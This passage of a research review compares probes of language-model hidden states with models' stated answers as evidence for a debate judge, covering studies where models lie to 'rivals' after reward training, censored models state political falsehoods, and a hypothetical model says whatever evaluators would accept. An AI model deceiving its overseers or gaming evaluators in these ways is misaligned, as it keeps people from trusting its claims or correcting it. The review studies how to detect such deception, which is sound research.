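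The probe may also respond to the style of the answers. A probe given only an answer's length scored 0.54, which rules out length. Probes fitted to the original answers still scored 0.93 on reworded answers to new questions, but the rewording only added openings such as "Simply put". If the true answers in TruthfulQA are more often denials, like "Nothing happens", a probe could exploit this and still pass both checks. A classifier trained on the same labels but given only the words of the answers would be a harder test.

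### From one dataset or model to another

A judge will rarely have labelled examples that closely resemble the disputed claim. When Cho and colleagues fitted probes to TruthfulQA and tested them on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER, the average AUROC ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 across eight models, with Qwen2-7B the highest. P(True) for Qwen2-7B averaged 0.94 on the same datasets without any labels. So a judge who took the probe that had performed best on misconceptions and applied it to ordinary questions would have done much worse than by asking the model.

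When the researchers fitted new probes to each dataset, the probes worked, so the information was still there and the old probes had learned the wrong direction. The contrast was greatest on HaluEval, which combines questions, passages and answers. The TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on it, so they tended to rank false answers above true ones. A probe fitted to HaluEval scored 0.99, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the TruthfulQA direction.

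Fitting one probe to several datasets at once helped a great deal. Cho and colleagues trained on three datasets and tested on a held-out fourth. Qwen2-7B rose from 0.66 to 0.91 and Mistral-7B from 0.39 to 0.81, and all five instruction-tuned models ended up between 0.73 and 0.91. The three GPT-2 models stayed between 0.50 and 0.56, but they are both the smallest models and the only ones without instruction tuning, so it isn't clear which difference explains their low scores. Even after joint training, the probe for Qwen2-7B did not beat P(True) on these datasets. The averages cover only the ordinary datasets, so they don't show whether a probe fitted to ordinary facts would detect misconceptions, which is where a judge would gain most from one.

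Probes did not transfer from one model to another either. A probe fitted to GPT-2 scored 0.59 on GPT-2-Medium, compared with 0.68 for GPT-2-Medium's own probe under the same conditions. The GPT-2-Medium probe scored 0.50 on GPT-2, and probes exchanged between GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B scored between 0.44 and 0.48. A judge who wants to probe both disputants therefore needs access to the hidden states of both and has to fit a separate probe for each.

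### Answers that a model recognises but does not give

Cho and colleagues scored reference answers that somebody else had written. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) instead scored the models' own answers, sampling 1,000 to each factual question from three open models. For each question, they paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and measured how often a method scored the correct one higher. This is AUROC within a single question, and it closely matches the situation of a judge choosing between two rival answers. One set of scores came from the model's output, including P(True), and the other from a supervised probe.

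The probe's share of correctly ordered pairs was on average 40% higher in relative terms, as an increase from 0.50 to 0.70 would be. On some questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts. In a debate, the opponent can supply the missing answer, and a probe might then classify it as correct.

These were ordinary facts, so the large gap seems to conflict with the near-tie Cho and colleagues found on ordinary questions. The choice of wrong answers may explain the difference. Wrong answers sampled from a model are plausible to that model, whereas the wrong options in a dataset may be easy to reject. If so, the gap should be larger in real disputes than in quizzes, because a disputant will normally defend an answer that is plausible to at least one capable model. But in this study too, the probe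 used labels and the output scores did not.

### Better calibration without better ranking

The next group of studies compared probes with the model's stated confidence in its own answers. The probes were applied to text that the model had written, so the results are not teacher-forced. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied forecasts of news events. The researchers knew the outcomes, but the models had to predict them from the question and retrieved news articles. The main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, trained specifically for forecasting. It reasoned about a question, gave an answer and stated a probability that the answer was right. The probe combined hidden states from throughout the reasoning to predict whether the answer was correct.

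On 3,020 forecasts, the probe was better calibrated than the model's stated probability, with an expected calibration error of 0.044 compared with 0.093. The model was overconfident. When it stated about 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated about 75%, it was right only 44% of the time. But the two methods ranked forecasts about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated probability, so the probe would not have helped a judge decide which of two forecasts to trust.

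This calibration gap is fairly easy to close. Someone with a record of past forecasts can replace each stated 93% with 70% and each stated 75% with 44%, which reduces the calibration error and leaves AUROC unchanged. This requires labels, but so did training the probe. Sarfati and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics after training it to state calibrated confidence. After similar recalibration, its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143. The probe was still better at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.929. The best alternative, the probability of the words in the response, scored 0.865.

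The probes also ranked forecasts better than the stated probabilities did in two models without special training for forecasting. On GLM-4.5-Air, AUROC was 0.783 for the probe and 0.691 for the stated probability, and on GLM-4.7-Flash it was 0.768 and 0.669. Part of the probes' lead came from cases where the model had already written its answer or a probability in its reasoning, which the probe could read. With those cases removed, the probe still led by 0.110 on GLM-4.5-Air, but its lead on GLM-4.7-Flash shrank to 0.055, which might be due to chance. Perhaps training a model to forecast makes its stated probability reflect the information a probe would find, although these models also differ in other ways.

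*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2027), a paper prepared for a conference that year, found that a probe ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than the model's written confidence did, and was better calibrated. It tested five open models with up to 32 billion parameters on factual recall, logic and mathematics. After a model had answered a factual question, the probe's AUROC was 0.10 higher than that of the written confidence, and its calibration error was 0.17 lower. The probe's AUROC was also higher by 0.15 on logic and 0.07 on mathematics. Recalibration would not remove these AUROC differences, because AUROC measures only ranking.

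However, these leads are over verbal confidence, which seems to be a weak form of stated answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* compared verbal confidence with the probability that each of four models gave to its chosen option in a multiple-choice test. The probability predicted correctness better in all four. For one of them, Gemma 3 27B, the researchers also fitted probes to hidden states at the last token before the answer. The probe at the best layer had an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for the probability, so there was no sign that the probes added information about correctness.

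This result doesn't refute the others. The probe read the model before it had settled on an answer, while the probes of Cho and colleagues read a question together with a complete answer. Both of Gemma's scores are also close to guessing. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions such as who won a particular engineering award in 2010. Gemma may have learned few of the answers, which would leave a probe little to extract.

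A probe can reliably detect an error without predicting whether the model's final answer will be wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026), researchers secretly inserted a wrong result into an earlier step while a model worked through multi-step arithmetic problems. Probes detected the wrong result with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five models tested. The same scores were nearly useless for predicting whether the final answer would be wrong, because a model sometimes recovers from the error and sometimes does not. Arithmetic differs from factual disputes, but a debate transcript may also contain a false statement, and a probe that reliably detects it would not thereby show whether a judge model had been misled.

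### When low calibration error is uninformative

Calibration error can also make a poor reading look good. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* compared three readings on the same 842 factual and mathematical questions: confidence stated in words, a probe, and agreement among ten sampled answers. It used Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Before testing the scores, the researchers adjusted them to match accuracy on separate questions. They also measured resolution, which is high when high-scoring answers are right much more often than low-scoring ones.

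| Reading | Calibration error (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in words | 0.037 | 0.032 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.070 | 0.064 |

The order reverses between the two columns. Only 28% of the answers were correct, so assigning every answer a 28% chance would give almost no calibration error but wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The verbal confidence came close to this. Resolution matters more than calibration for a judge, who has to choose between particular claims.

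Agreement among sampled answers had the best resolution. It needs no access to hidden states, but it takes about ten times as much computation as a single answer. The comparison is a little unfair to the probe, because the researchers had trained it to predict whether the sampled answers would agree, so it could hardly be expected to beat agreement itself. Agreement would not help with misconceptions, because repeated sampling reveals when a model is guessing but not when it is confidently wrong. Semantic entropy, which is also based on agreement, scored only 0.58 for Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA.

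### Labels, prompts and the choice of model

Almost all the probes that beat the stated answer by a wide margin were trained on labels, which the stated answer didn't use. The GLM probes, for example, learned from 11,835 forecasts with known outcomes. Researchers could use the same labels to try to improve the stated answer, by including them as worked examples in the prompt, fine-tuning the model or recalibrating its confidence. Kadavath and colleagues had already found that worked examples improve the calibration of P(True). Without such a test, a supervised probe's lead shows that the hidden states contain useful information, but not that the model couldn't be prompted or trained to state it.

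Comparing CCS with zero-shot answers is fairer, since neither method learns from labelled examples. CCS led by a few points of accuracy on the ten datasets of Burns and colleagues, and by 0.16 in AUROC for Qwen2-7B on misconceptions, using the higher figure for P(True). These differences are better estimates of what probing adds when nobody has labels for similar claims.

The wording of the question is a second source of unfairness. *Measurement Validity* asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five phrases, and as a choice between answering and passing. If these measured the same thing, they should have ranked answers similarly, but the correlations between them were 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

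The third format also shows how little the numbers meant. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two and a pass scored zero. With a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score from answering is

$$p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$$

which is positive when $p$ is above two-thirds. A model that is 90% confident should therefore always answer. The models stated a confidence of 90 or more in 87% of cases, yet they passed on 27% of those same questions. A judge who had seen only the number would have thought them sure of nearly everything.

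A prompt that works on one model can fail on another. *Causal Evidence* told models to hand a question to a more knowledgeable system whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. This worked on GPT-4o, but Gemma 3 27B almost never handed over a question until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the instruction, and 13 of them made Gemma hand over more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%. Researchers who tested only the original prompt might have concluded that Gemma could not act on its confidence.

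Researchers usually search harder for a good probe than for a good prompt. Kale fitted probes at regular intervals through each model's layers and reported the one with the lowest calibration error on validation data. A judge who relies on stated answers should therefore ask each question in several ways and distrust an answer that changes with the wording. Probes also depend on the wording, but in tests by Burns and colleagues, the accuracy of CCS varied about half as much between prompts as zero-shot accuracy did.

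Some of what a probe detects may be visible in the question itself. *Measurement Validity* compared its probes with a classifier that used only which words a question contained. Both predicted whether the model's sampled answers would agree. In 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, the word classifier did at least as well as the probe at the first layer where the probe became informative. In later layers, the probes did better than the word classifier in all 11 tests. So the hidden states added something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. Probes that predict correctness need the same control, because some topics are harder than others and a probe can score well by detecting the topic.

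Finally, nearly all of this evidence comes from open models that are small by current standards, because researchers need access to the hidden states. Kale also tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but could only ask them for their confidence. The confidence they stated before answering had an average AUROC of 0.61 on factual recall, the same as for the open models, and 0.73 on logic, compared with 0.56 for the open models. Stated confidence is therefore better in larger models in some areas, and these tests don't show whether probes would still outperform it in those models.

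When a judge can choose which model to consult, that choice may matter more than the method. On the same SimpleQA questions, Gemma's hidden states scored 0.59, its output probabilities scored 0.62, and GPT-4o's output probabilities scored 0.90. Part of GPT-4o's lead may come from the wrong options, which a smaller Gemma model wrote and which may have been especially likely to mislead the larger one. Even so, a judge with access to GPT-4o would have had little reason to probe Gemma.

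## Experiments with models that state falsehoods

Ordinary accuracy tests don't push a model towards false answers. In a debate, however, a model may defend a false claim because of its assigned side, its training or a false statement in its prompt. If its hidden states still encode whether the claim is true, a probe could provide more useful evidence than the model's arguments.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) points out that reading hidden states can help even if it is no more accurate than the model's output or human annotators, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose a debater's yes/no answers and a probe's are each right on 70% of claims. If both are wrong on the same claims, the probe adds nothing. If their errors are independent, they agree on 58% of claims and are right on 84% of those.

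### Models that err for one character

Mallen and colleagues needed models that give false answers although they represent the true ones. They took eight open models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, and fine-tuned a separate copy of each on each of 12 sets of two-option questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Every prompt names a character, and the training answer is correct if the character is Alice but follows a systematic mistake if it is Bob. In the addition questions, for example, Bob expects the first digit of a sum to be one too high, so he accepts 123 + 45 = 268 and rejects 168. He places a city in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, and he takes the largest city in a region to be its capital. Other sets cover other kinds of arithmetic, book authors, science questions, product reviews and whether one sentence implies another.

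In four of the sets, the prompt asks what the character thinks, as in "Does Bob think that Sydney is in the Northern hemisphere?" The models are trained to answer "yes", which correctly describes Bob's belief even though the belief is false. They are therefore more like debaters assigned a side than like liars.

The main test fits a probe on Alice's prompts, with correct labels, and applies it to Bob's. On Alice's prompts the model gives the correct answer, so the probe could learn to detect either what is correct or what the model answers. If it learns to detect the model's answer, it will repeat Bob's mistakes. A harder version fits the probe only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applies it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. This is closer to the situation of a judge, who has labels only for easier claims.

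Mallen and colleagues score each probe by how much of a gap it closes:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

A probe fitted to Bob's answers on Bob's prompts sets the floor, with an average score of 0.53 for ranking true claims above false ones. A probe fitted to the correct answers on Alice's prompts sets the ceiling, with an average score of 0.89 in the main test and 0.87 on hard questions.

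| Method | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference of means | 76% | 69% |
| Difference of means, corrected for covariance | 73% | 60% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |
| Top principal component | 66% | 54% |

In the harder test, the best method had an AUROC of 0.79. The researchers also fitted a probe with correct labels on Bob's own prompts. It scored 0.862 on his hard questions, and the equivalent probe for Alice scored 0.867 on hers, so very little information was missing from the hidden states. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from fitting the probe on easy, truthful examples.

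The researchers also ran the test in reverse, fitting probes to Bob's wrong answers on his prompts and applying them to Alice's prompts. These probes did not switch to the model's correct output either. The hidden states seem to carry both characters' answers, and the labels used to train a probe determine which one it detects.

Fine-tuning barely changed the models' answers about capitals, authors and science, the sets that most resemble a factual dispute. This left almost no gap to recover, so the scores on those sets mean little (plain logistic regression got −93% on capitals), which the averages don't show. The clear successes were on arithmetic, reviews, sentence implication and hemispheres.

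### Choosing a layer and a method

Probes transferred best from the middle layers. Early layers carried little information about the answer, and probes in later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth. Mallen and colleagues therefore use the earliest layer whose margin above 0.5 on Alice's held-out questions is at least 95% of the best layer's margin. If the best layer scores 0.90, they use the first to reach 0.88. A judge can apply this rule with labels from truthful contexts alone. A judge who chose the most accurate layer might pick a late one and end up reading the debater's assigned answer.

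CCS and the principal component were less accurate than the supervised methods, but they rarely followed the model's output. Their accuracy on Alice's easy questions was also a good predictor of their accuracy on Bob's hard ones, much more so than for supervised probes. These methods need no labels, so they can be fitted on all the questions, including Bob's, but doing so lowered CCS from 54% to 15% and the principal component from 54% to 36%. This may be partly because CCS can pick out a character's opinion instead of the truth. CCS also did much worse when the prompt wording varied. On Mistral 7B, it recovered 67% of the gap with one template and none with a mixture of templates, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. Ending every prompt with "Is the statement factually correct?" brought CCS back to 52%.

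Even without learning the right answer, a judge might find it useful to be warned that a debater's answer doesn't depend on what is true. To produce such a warning, Mallen and colleagues recorded the probes' scores at every layer on Alice's easy questions and measured how far new scores were from that pattern. With the best probes, this distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95, although the detector was built without any examples from Bob. The detector may have partly responded to Bob's name, since the covariance-corrected probes still gave AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.88 on the three sets where the models answered almost the same way for both characters.

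### Truth and the prescribed answer

The quirky models were a favourable case, because the probes usually learned truth even though their labels fitted the model's output equally well. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a game in which they often learn the other thing. A system prompt gives the model the value of an access flag, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the value. The model is supposed to give an ally the true value and a rival the opposite, so the prescribed answers are:

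| | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| Flag is 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Flag is 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a researcher fits a probe only on the ally column, where the model is expected to be truthful. The flag and the prescribed answer are identical there, so the labels cannot determine which one the probe detects. In the rival column they are opposites, so a probe that detects the flag will rank the trials correctly, and one that detects the prescribed answer will rank them backwards. On those trials, a probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

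The main model was a Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to give every rival a false answer. At the final layer, a probe fitted only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials. A probe fitted on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had hidden or discarded the truth. In all five setups where reward training had produced a reliable deceiver, spanning three model families, the ally-only probes scored at most 0.056 and the mixed ones 1.000.

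Adding examples where the model answers falsely and someone has labelled the truth therefore resolves the confusion, because a probe that follows the prescribed answer fits those labels badly. The mixed probes were also trained on about twice as many examples (700 against roughly 350), and the experiment did not compare probes trained on equal numbers, so some of the improvement may come from the additional data.

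Someone who knows that the speaker is lying can get nearly perfect information from a probe with an AUROC of 0.006 by reversing every score, but a judge doesn't know in advance whether the speaker is lying. If an ally-only probe follows the prescribed answer, it will score both the honest and the dishonest debater's claims as true, so the judge would learn only what each debater stated.

Independent evidence indicates that a probe can pick up a prescribed answer. In a 2025 experiment that Tiwari and colleagues later built on, Long and colleagues instructed models to respond truthfully, deceptively or with no preference. Linear probes could predict the instructed answer in all three cases.

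How well the probes work also depends on the layer. In the Gemma model, the ally-only probe still detected truth in the middle layers but began to fail around layers 24 to 26 of 42. In one Llama model, it was perfect only in layers 10 to 13 of 32. Some ally-only probes still worked at the last layer. Two of the models never learned the game properly and gave rivals the same value whatever the flag was. The probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on those models.

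A judge who checks a probe only on settled questions that a model answers honestly can't tell which kind of probe it is. Another experiment gave Llama-3.1-8B an instruction to deceive rivals, worded in several ways. For one wording, it compared a probe fitted on ally trials under that wording with a probe carried over from a different wording. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the first scored 0.080 and the second 0.986.

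### Stated facts and inferred facts

In this game, unlike in a dispute about Australia's capital, the prompt contains the flag's value, so the mixed probe might be detecting a leftover copy of the prompt rather than anything the model worked out. *The Truth Was Never Gone* therefore includes a version in which the model has to infer the value by comparing the lengths of two queues under a stated rule. In Gemma-2-9B, mixed probes could detect a stated value by layer 4. On an inferred value, they did no better than chance up to layer 16, and then rose to 1.000. That delay suggests they were detecting the result of a computation.

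This version is weaker evidence about deception, though. The experiment used instructed models because three attempts at reward training failed to produce a model that reliably deceived rivals about an inferred value. In a repeat run, Gemma gave false answers to only 54.5% of rivals. A mixed probe fitted where the prompt stated the value also scored as low as 0.282 in a reward-trained Gemma model that had to infer it, even though probes fitted to the new task reached 1.000. So a probe fitted to labelled lies of one kind may not work on lies of another kind.

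### Models that censor political facts

In both of these experiments, researchers created the falsehoods they wanted to detect. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) instead uses released models that already stated falsehoods. Chinese developers train their models to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. When asked about these topics, the models often refuse to answer, change the subject or make false claims.

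The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 such topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used 10 of these to tune their methods and 90 for the test. For reference, they collected more than 1,500 facts from answers by the uncensored model GPT-4.1 mini and had another model check the facts. They tested Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

Both models sometimes answered correctly, which suggests that their false answers did not simply reflect ignorance. The researchers also fine-tuned the smaller model on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics. Over ten attempts per question, the share of reference facts it got right rose from 26% to 73%. The fine-tuning data contained none of those facts, so the model must already have held them.

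The next step was to detect which answers were untruthful. Two of the methods just ask the model. In "classification", it evaluates its answer as if another system had written it. In "confession", it answers a follow-up question about whether its last response contained inaccurate or biased statements. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of untruthful answers a method flags and the share of truthful answers it passes, so guessing gives 50%.

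| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini as classifier | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| Classification | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| Confession | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Probe | 71.3% | 82.7% |

Asking the model to classify its answer clearly beat the probe on the larger model and tied with it on the smaller one. So even when a model's first answer is false, a second stated answer may be quite accurate, and a judge should try to get one before examining hidden states. How the judge asks matters a great deal. The smaller model confessed to errors after 20.5% of its untruthful answers and 51.6% of its truthful ones, so a confession made it more likely that the answer was truthful. A judge would do better to present a debater's claim to a fresh copy of the model, without mentioning who made it.

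The probe and the classification prompt made different kinds of mistakes on the smaller model. The probe wrongly flagged only 3.2% of truthful answers but missed 31.3% of untruthful ones. The classification prompt missed only 4.5% of untruthful answers but wrongly flagged 29.0% of truthful ones, with a standard error of 9 points. A judge with both could give more weight to the probe when it flags an answer and to the classification prompt when it passes one. The probe didn't have this advantage on Qwen3-32B, where it wrongly flagged 43.0% of truthful answers, compared with 8.3% for the classification prompt.

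The researchers fitted these probes on 306 pairs of examples. In each pair, the model gave the same true statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, but the user asked for accurate information in one case and false information in the other. The probes therefore learned to detect a request for falsehood, and their training data contained no false responses. Casademunt and colleagues take the probes' success on censored answers as evidence that the models represent whether those answers are true. That is plausible, but a probe of this kind could also respond to an evasive manner or a sensitive topic. The 43.0% figure is consistent with that possibility, since the researchers had set the threshold so that the probe would flag only 1% of ordinary chat responses.

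The two probes also had weak validation results, with AUROCs of 0.606 and 0.527 on TruthfulQA and 0.553 and 0.555 on answers to the ten tuning questions. It isn't clear why the smaller model's probe then did so well on the 90 test questions. The test was easier than a real dispute in one respect, because the researchers left out answers on which their measures of honesty disagreed.

The researchers tested much larger models only with methods that work through the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness, DeepSeek-R1's answers averaged 15.3. The average rose to 76.9 when the prompt began with 16 correctly answered questions from TruthfulQA, and to 82.6 when the model instead continued a document in which a censored AI's reply precedes that of an "Unbiased AI". The worked examples may have helped simply because a long context weakens the censorship, since unrelated chat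 examples also made Qwen3-32B's answers more honest. The reason hardly matters to a judge as long as the answers improve, but these methods might work less well on a more thoroughly trained model.

### Falsehoods that nobody trained into a model

A model could also learn to mislead without anyone intending it, for example if its training rewarded convincing answers over correct ones. Experiments on the quirky models can show that truth remains readable after a small, deliberate change to a model that already represented it, but they are a poor guide to how a model would represent truth if it had learned to mislead over its whole training. Even switching from light to full fine-tuning reduced the share of the gap that the difference of means recovered, from 68% to 57%. Mallen and colleagues also doubt that a model keeps every character's beliefs readable in every context, since a hidden state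 can hold only so much information.

The access-flag game has a similar limit, because a reward table or an explicit instruction produced every lie. It does bear on whether one kind of lie can stand in for another. A judge who needs examples of false answers could assign a model the wrong side of settled questions, but those would be instructed lies. In Gemma and Qwen models whose instructed and reward-trained versions followed the game equally reliably, ally-only probes scored 0.000 on both versions. In Llama-3.1-8B, they scored 0.000 on the reward-trained liar and at least 0.985 on the instructed one, but the instructed model was also less consistent. Instructed lies may therefore be a reasonable substitute, although *The Truth Was Never Gone* claims only that the difference seen in Llama did not reappear. The paper also cites Panfilov and colleagues, who applied probes fitted on instructed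 lies to models that deceived without instruction. The probes separated honest from deceptive answers in one model and failed in another.

The censored models are closer to ordinary use, but their falsehoods are not accidental either, because developers trained them to avoid known topics. The researchers therefore knew where to look and could check the answers against an uncensored model. This design does not test whether a probe would find falsehoods on a topic nobody suspected, or sycophantic falsehoods that match what a user already believes.

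Davide and Collovà studied Minerva-7B when it repeated false statements from its prompts, which it had not been trained to state. At the layer where the probe worked best, about a third of the way up the model, it detected the truth in 18 of 29 cases and gave false alarms on 4 of 20 prompts with true premises. A debater could likewise repeat false claims it reads from its opponent. But a model misled by a prompt differs from one whose training favours misleading answers.

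The hardest case for a probe is a model that never tracks truth. Mallen and colleagues describe one that always relies on some other mechanism, which gives true answers wherever people can check them and departs from the truth only where they can't. Such a model might produce whatever its evaluators would accept. Every labelled example would then fit both truth and the evaluators' approval, just as the ally column fits both the flag and the prescribed answer. The remedy from the access-flag game isn't available here, because it needs labelled examples where truth and approval differ, and nobody can label those claims.

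## Transfer to new datasets, wordings and contexts

A judge has to fit a probe to settled claims and hope that it still works on the disputed one. The settled claims are usually short and affirmative, like "The city of Paris is in France". A disputed claim may instead be a denial, combine several facts, or appear in the middle of a long argument. Any of these differences can make a probe fail, sometimes so badly that it ranks false claims above true ones.

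### Negated claims

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann tested the kind of classifier that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on affirmative statements. When they inserted "not" into the same statements, accuracy fell by roughly 20%, according to Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025). Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifier had learned something that correlates with truth in its training statements but not elsewhere.

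Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions instead of one. They approximate the hidden state $h$ of a statement as

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average hidden state for the topic, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ reverses with negation: among affirmative statements the true ones lie further along it, but among negated statements the false ones do.

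If $t_G$ is an arrow pointing right and $t_P$ is an arrow of the same length pointing up, four claims about Australia's capital form the corners of a square. The true claims are on the right, with "Canberra is the capital of Australia" at the top and "Sydney is not the capital" at the bottom. The false claims are on the left, with "Canberra is not the capital" at the top and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" at the bottom. Fitting a probe only to the affirmative claims involves just the upper-right and lower-left corners, and the obvious direction is the diagonal that joins them. Both denials fall at the same point along that diagonal, so the probe can't tell them apart.

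If the vertical arrow, $t_P$, is longer than the horizontal one, $t_G$, the square becomes a tall rectangle and the probe scores false denials higher than true ones. The table shows the scores from a difference-of-means probe fitted only to affirmative claims, when $t_G$ has length 1 and $t_P$ has length 0.5, 1 or 2.

| Claim | $t_P$ = 0.5 | $t_P$ = 1 | $t_P$ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital (true) | 1.25 | 2 | 5 |
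| Sydney is the capital (false) | −1.25 | −2 | −5 |
| Sydney is not the capital (true) | 0.75 | 0 | −3 |
| Canberra is not the capital (false) | −0.75 | 0 | 3 |

All three probes classify the affirmative claims perfectly, so a test on affirmative claims would not reveal the problem.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that the balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. The study fitted a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on other affirmative statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers separated true and false negated statements well.

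The drawing accounts for this. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ about 10%. Variation grows with the square of length, so $t_P$ was about twice as long as $t_G$, as in the last column of the table. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in the middle layers $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$. Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12 in a closely related model. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional picture as a snapshot of a transition within the model rather than a universal property of how models represent truth.

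Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute failures of transfer more to the model than to the probe. They fitted probes to affirmative statements on six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is lenient because 0.5 is chance level. They also probed each model at only one layer. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly matched, so part of the apparent effect of capability may come from the choice of layer.

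A judge can mostly fix this failure by also training the probe on negated claims, which need no new labelling because negating a settled claim reverses its label. Bürger and colleagues fitted probes to affirmative and negated statements on five of six topics and tested them on the sixth. Logistic regression classified 94.6% correctly, the difference of means 92.2% and CCS 84.8%. In LLaMA3-8B, $t_G$ alone separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. It also worked on German translations and on statements joined by "and" or "or", none of which were in the training data.

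### New subjects and harder tasks

Other changes are harder to cover because a judge can't list every subject and type of question in advance. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) fitted a probe to TruthfulQA and got a result similar to that of Cho and colleagues. The probe classified 82% of new TruthfulQA examples correctly but only 54% on eight other datasets, while asking the model directly was correct 63% of the time on both.

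They then trained probes on the activations of LLaMA2-7B-chat, using 41 datasets that covered 14 types of task, and tested them on the same eight datasets, whose tasks were not among the 14. The test tasks included answering trivia questions, summarising articles and completing stories. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the whole model on the same labels to judge whether an answer was correct.

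| Method | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on 41 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 63.3% | 64.8% |
| Logistic regression | 54.4% | 69.2% |
| Difference of means | 50.7% | 70.5% |
| Fine-tuned model | 56.5% | 77.7% |

With varied training data, the probes went from clearly worse than asking the model to clearly better. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that one boundary between true and false, a "hyperplane", works for many tasks. Variety mattered much more than quantity, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. The difference-of-means probe beat the better of the two baselines by 12.8 points on Mistral-7B but by only 1.2 on LLaMA2-13B-chat.

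The fine-tuned model in the last row was trained on the same labels as the probes, but it outputs a verdict, which is a stated answer. It beat the probes by about 7 points on new tasks. A judge with dozens of labelled datasets and the ability to train the model might therefore do better to train it to answer than to use a probe. When the training data covered only one of the 14 types of task, the probes transferred better than the fine-tuned model, but this did not hold for training on TruthfulQA alone.

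Azizian and colleagues are much more pessimistic. They fitted probes to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had answered correctly on seven datasets. Probes for three general-knowledge datasets worked on one another's data, but those for biology and mathematics mostly worked only on their own subjects. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The word "orthogonal" in the paper's title overstates this. A similarity of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in Qwen's 3,584-dimensional hidden state would typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

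Their other tests are harder to dismiss. A probe fitted to six of the datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than one fitted to the seventh itself. The best weighted sum they found of the six separate directions also fell short, even though they chose the weights using labels from the seventh dataset. So the six directions together lacked something needed for the seventh task. A more complex probe, which could send different inputs to different specialised classifiers, did no better.

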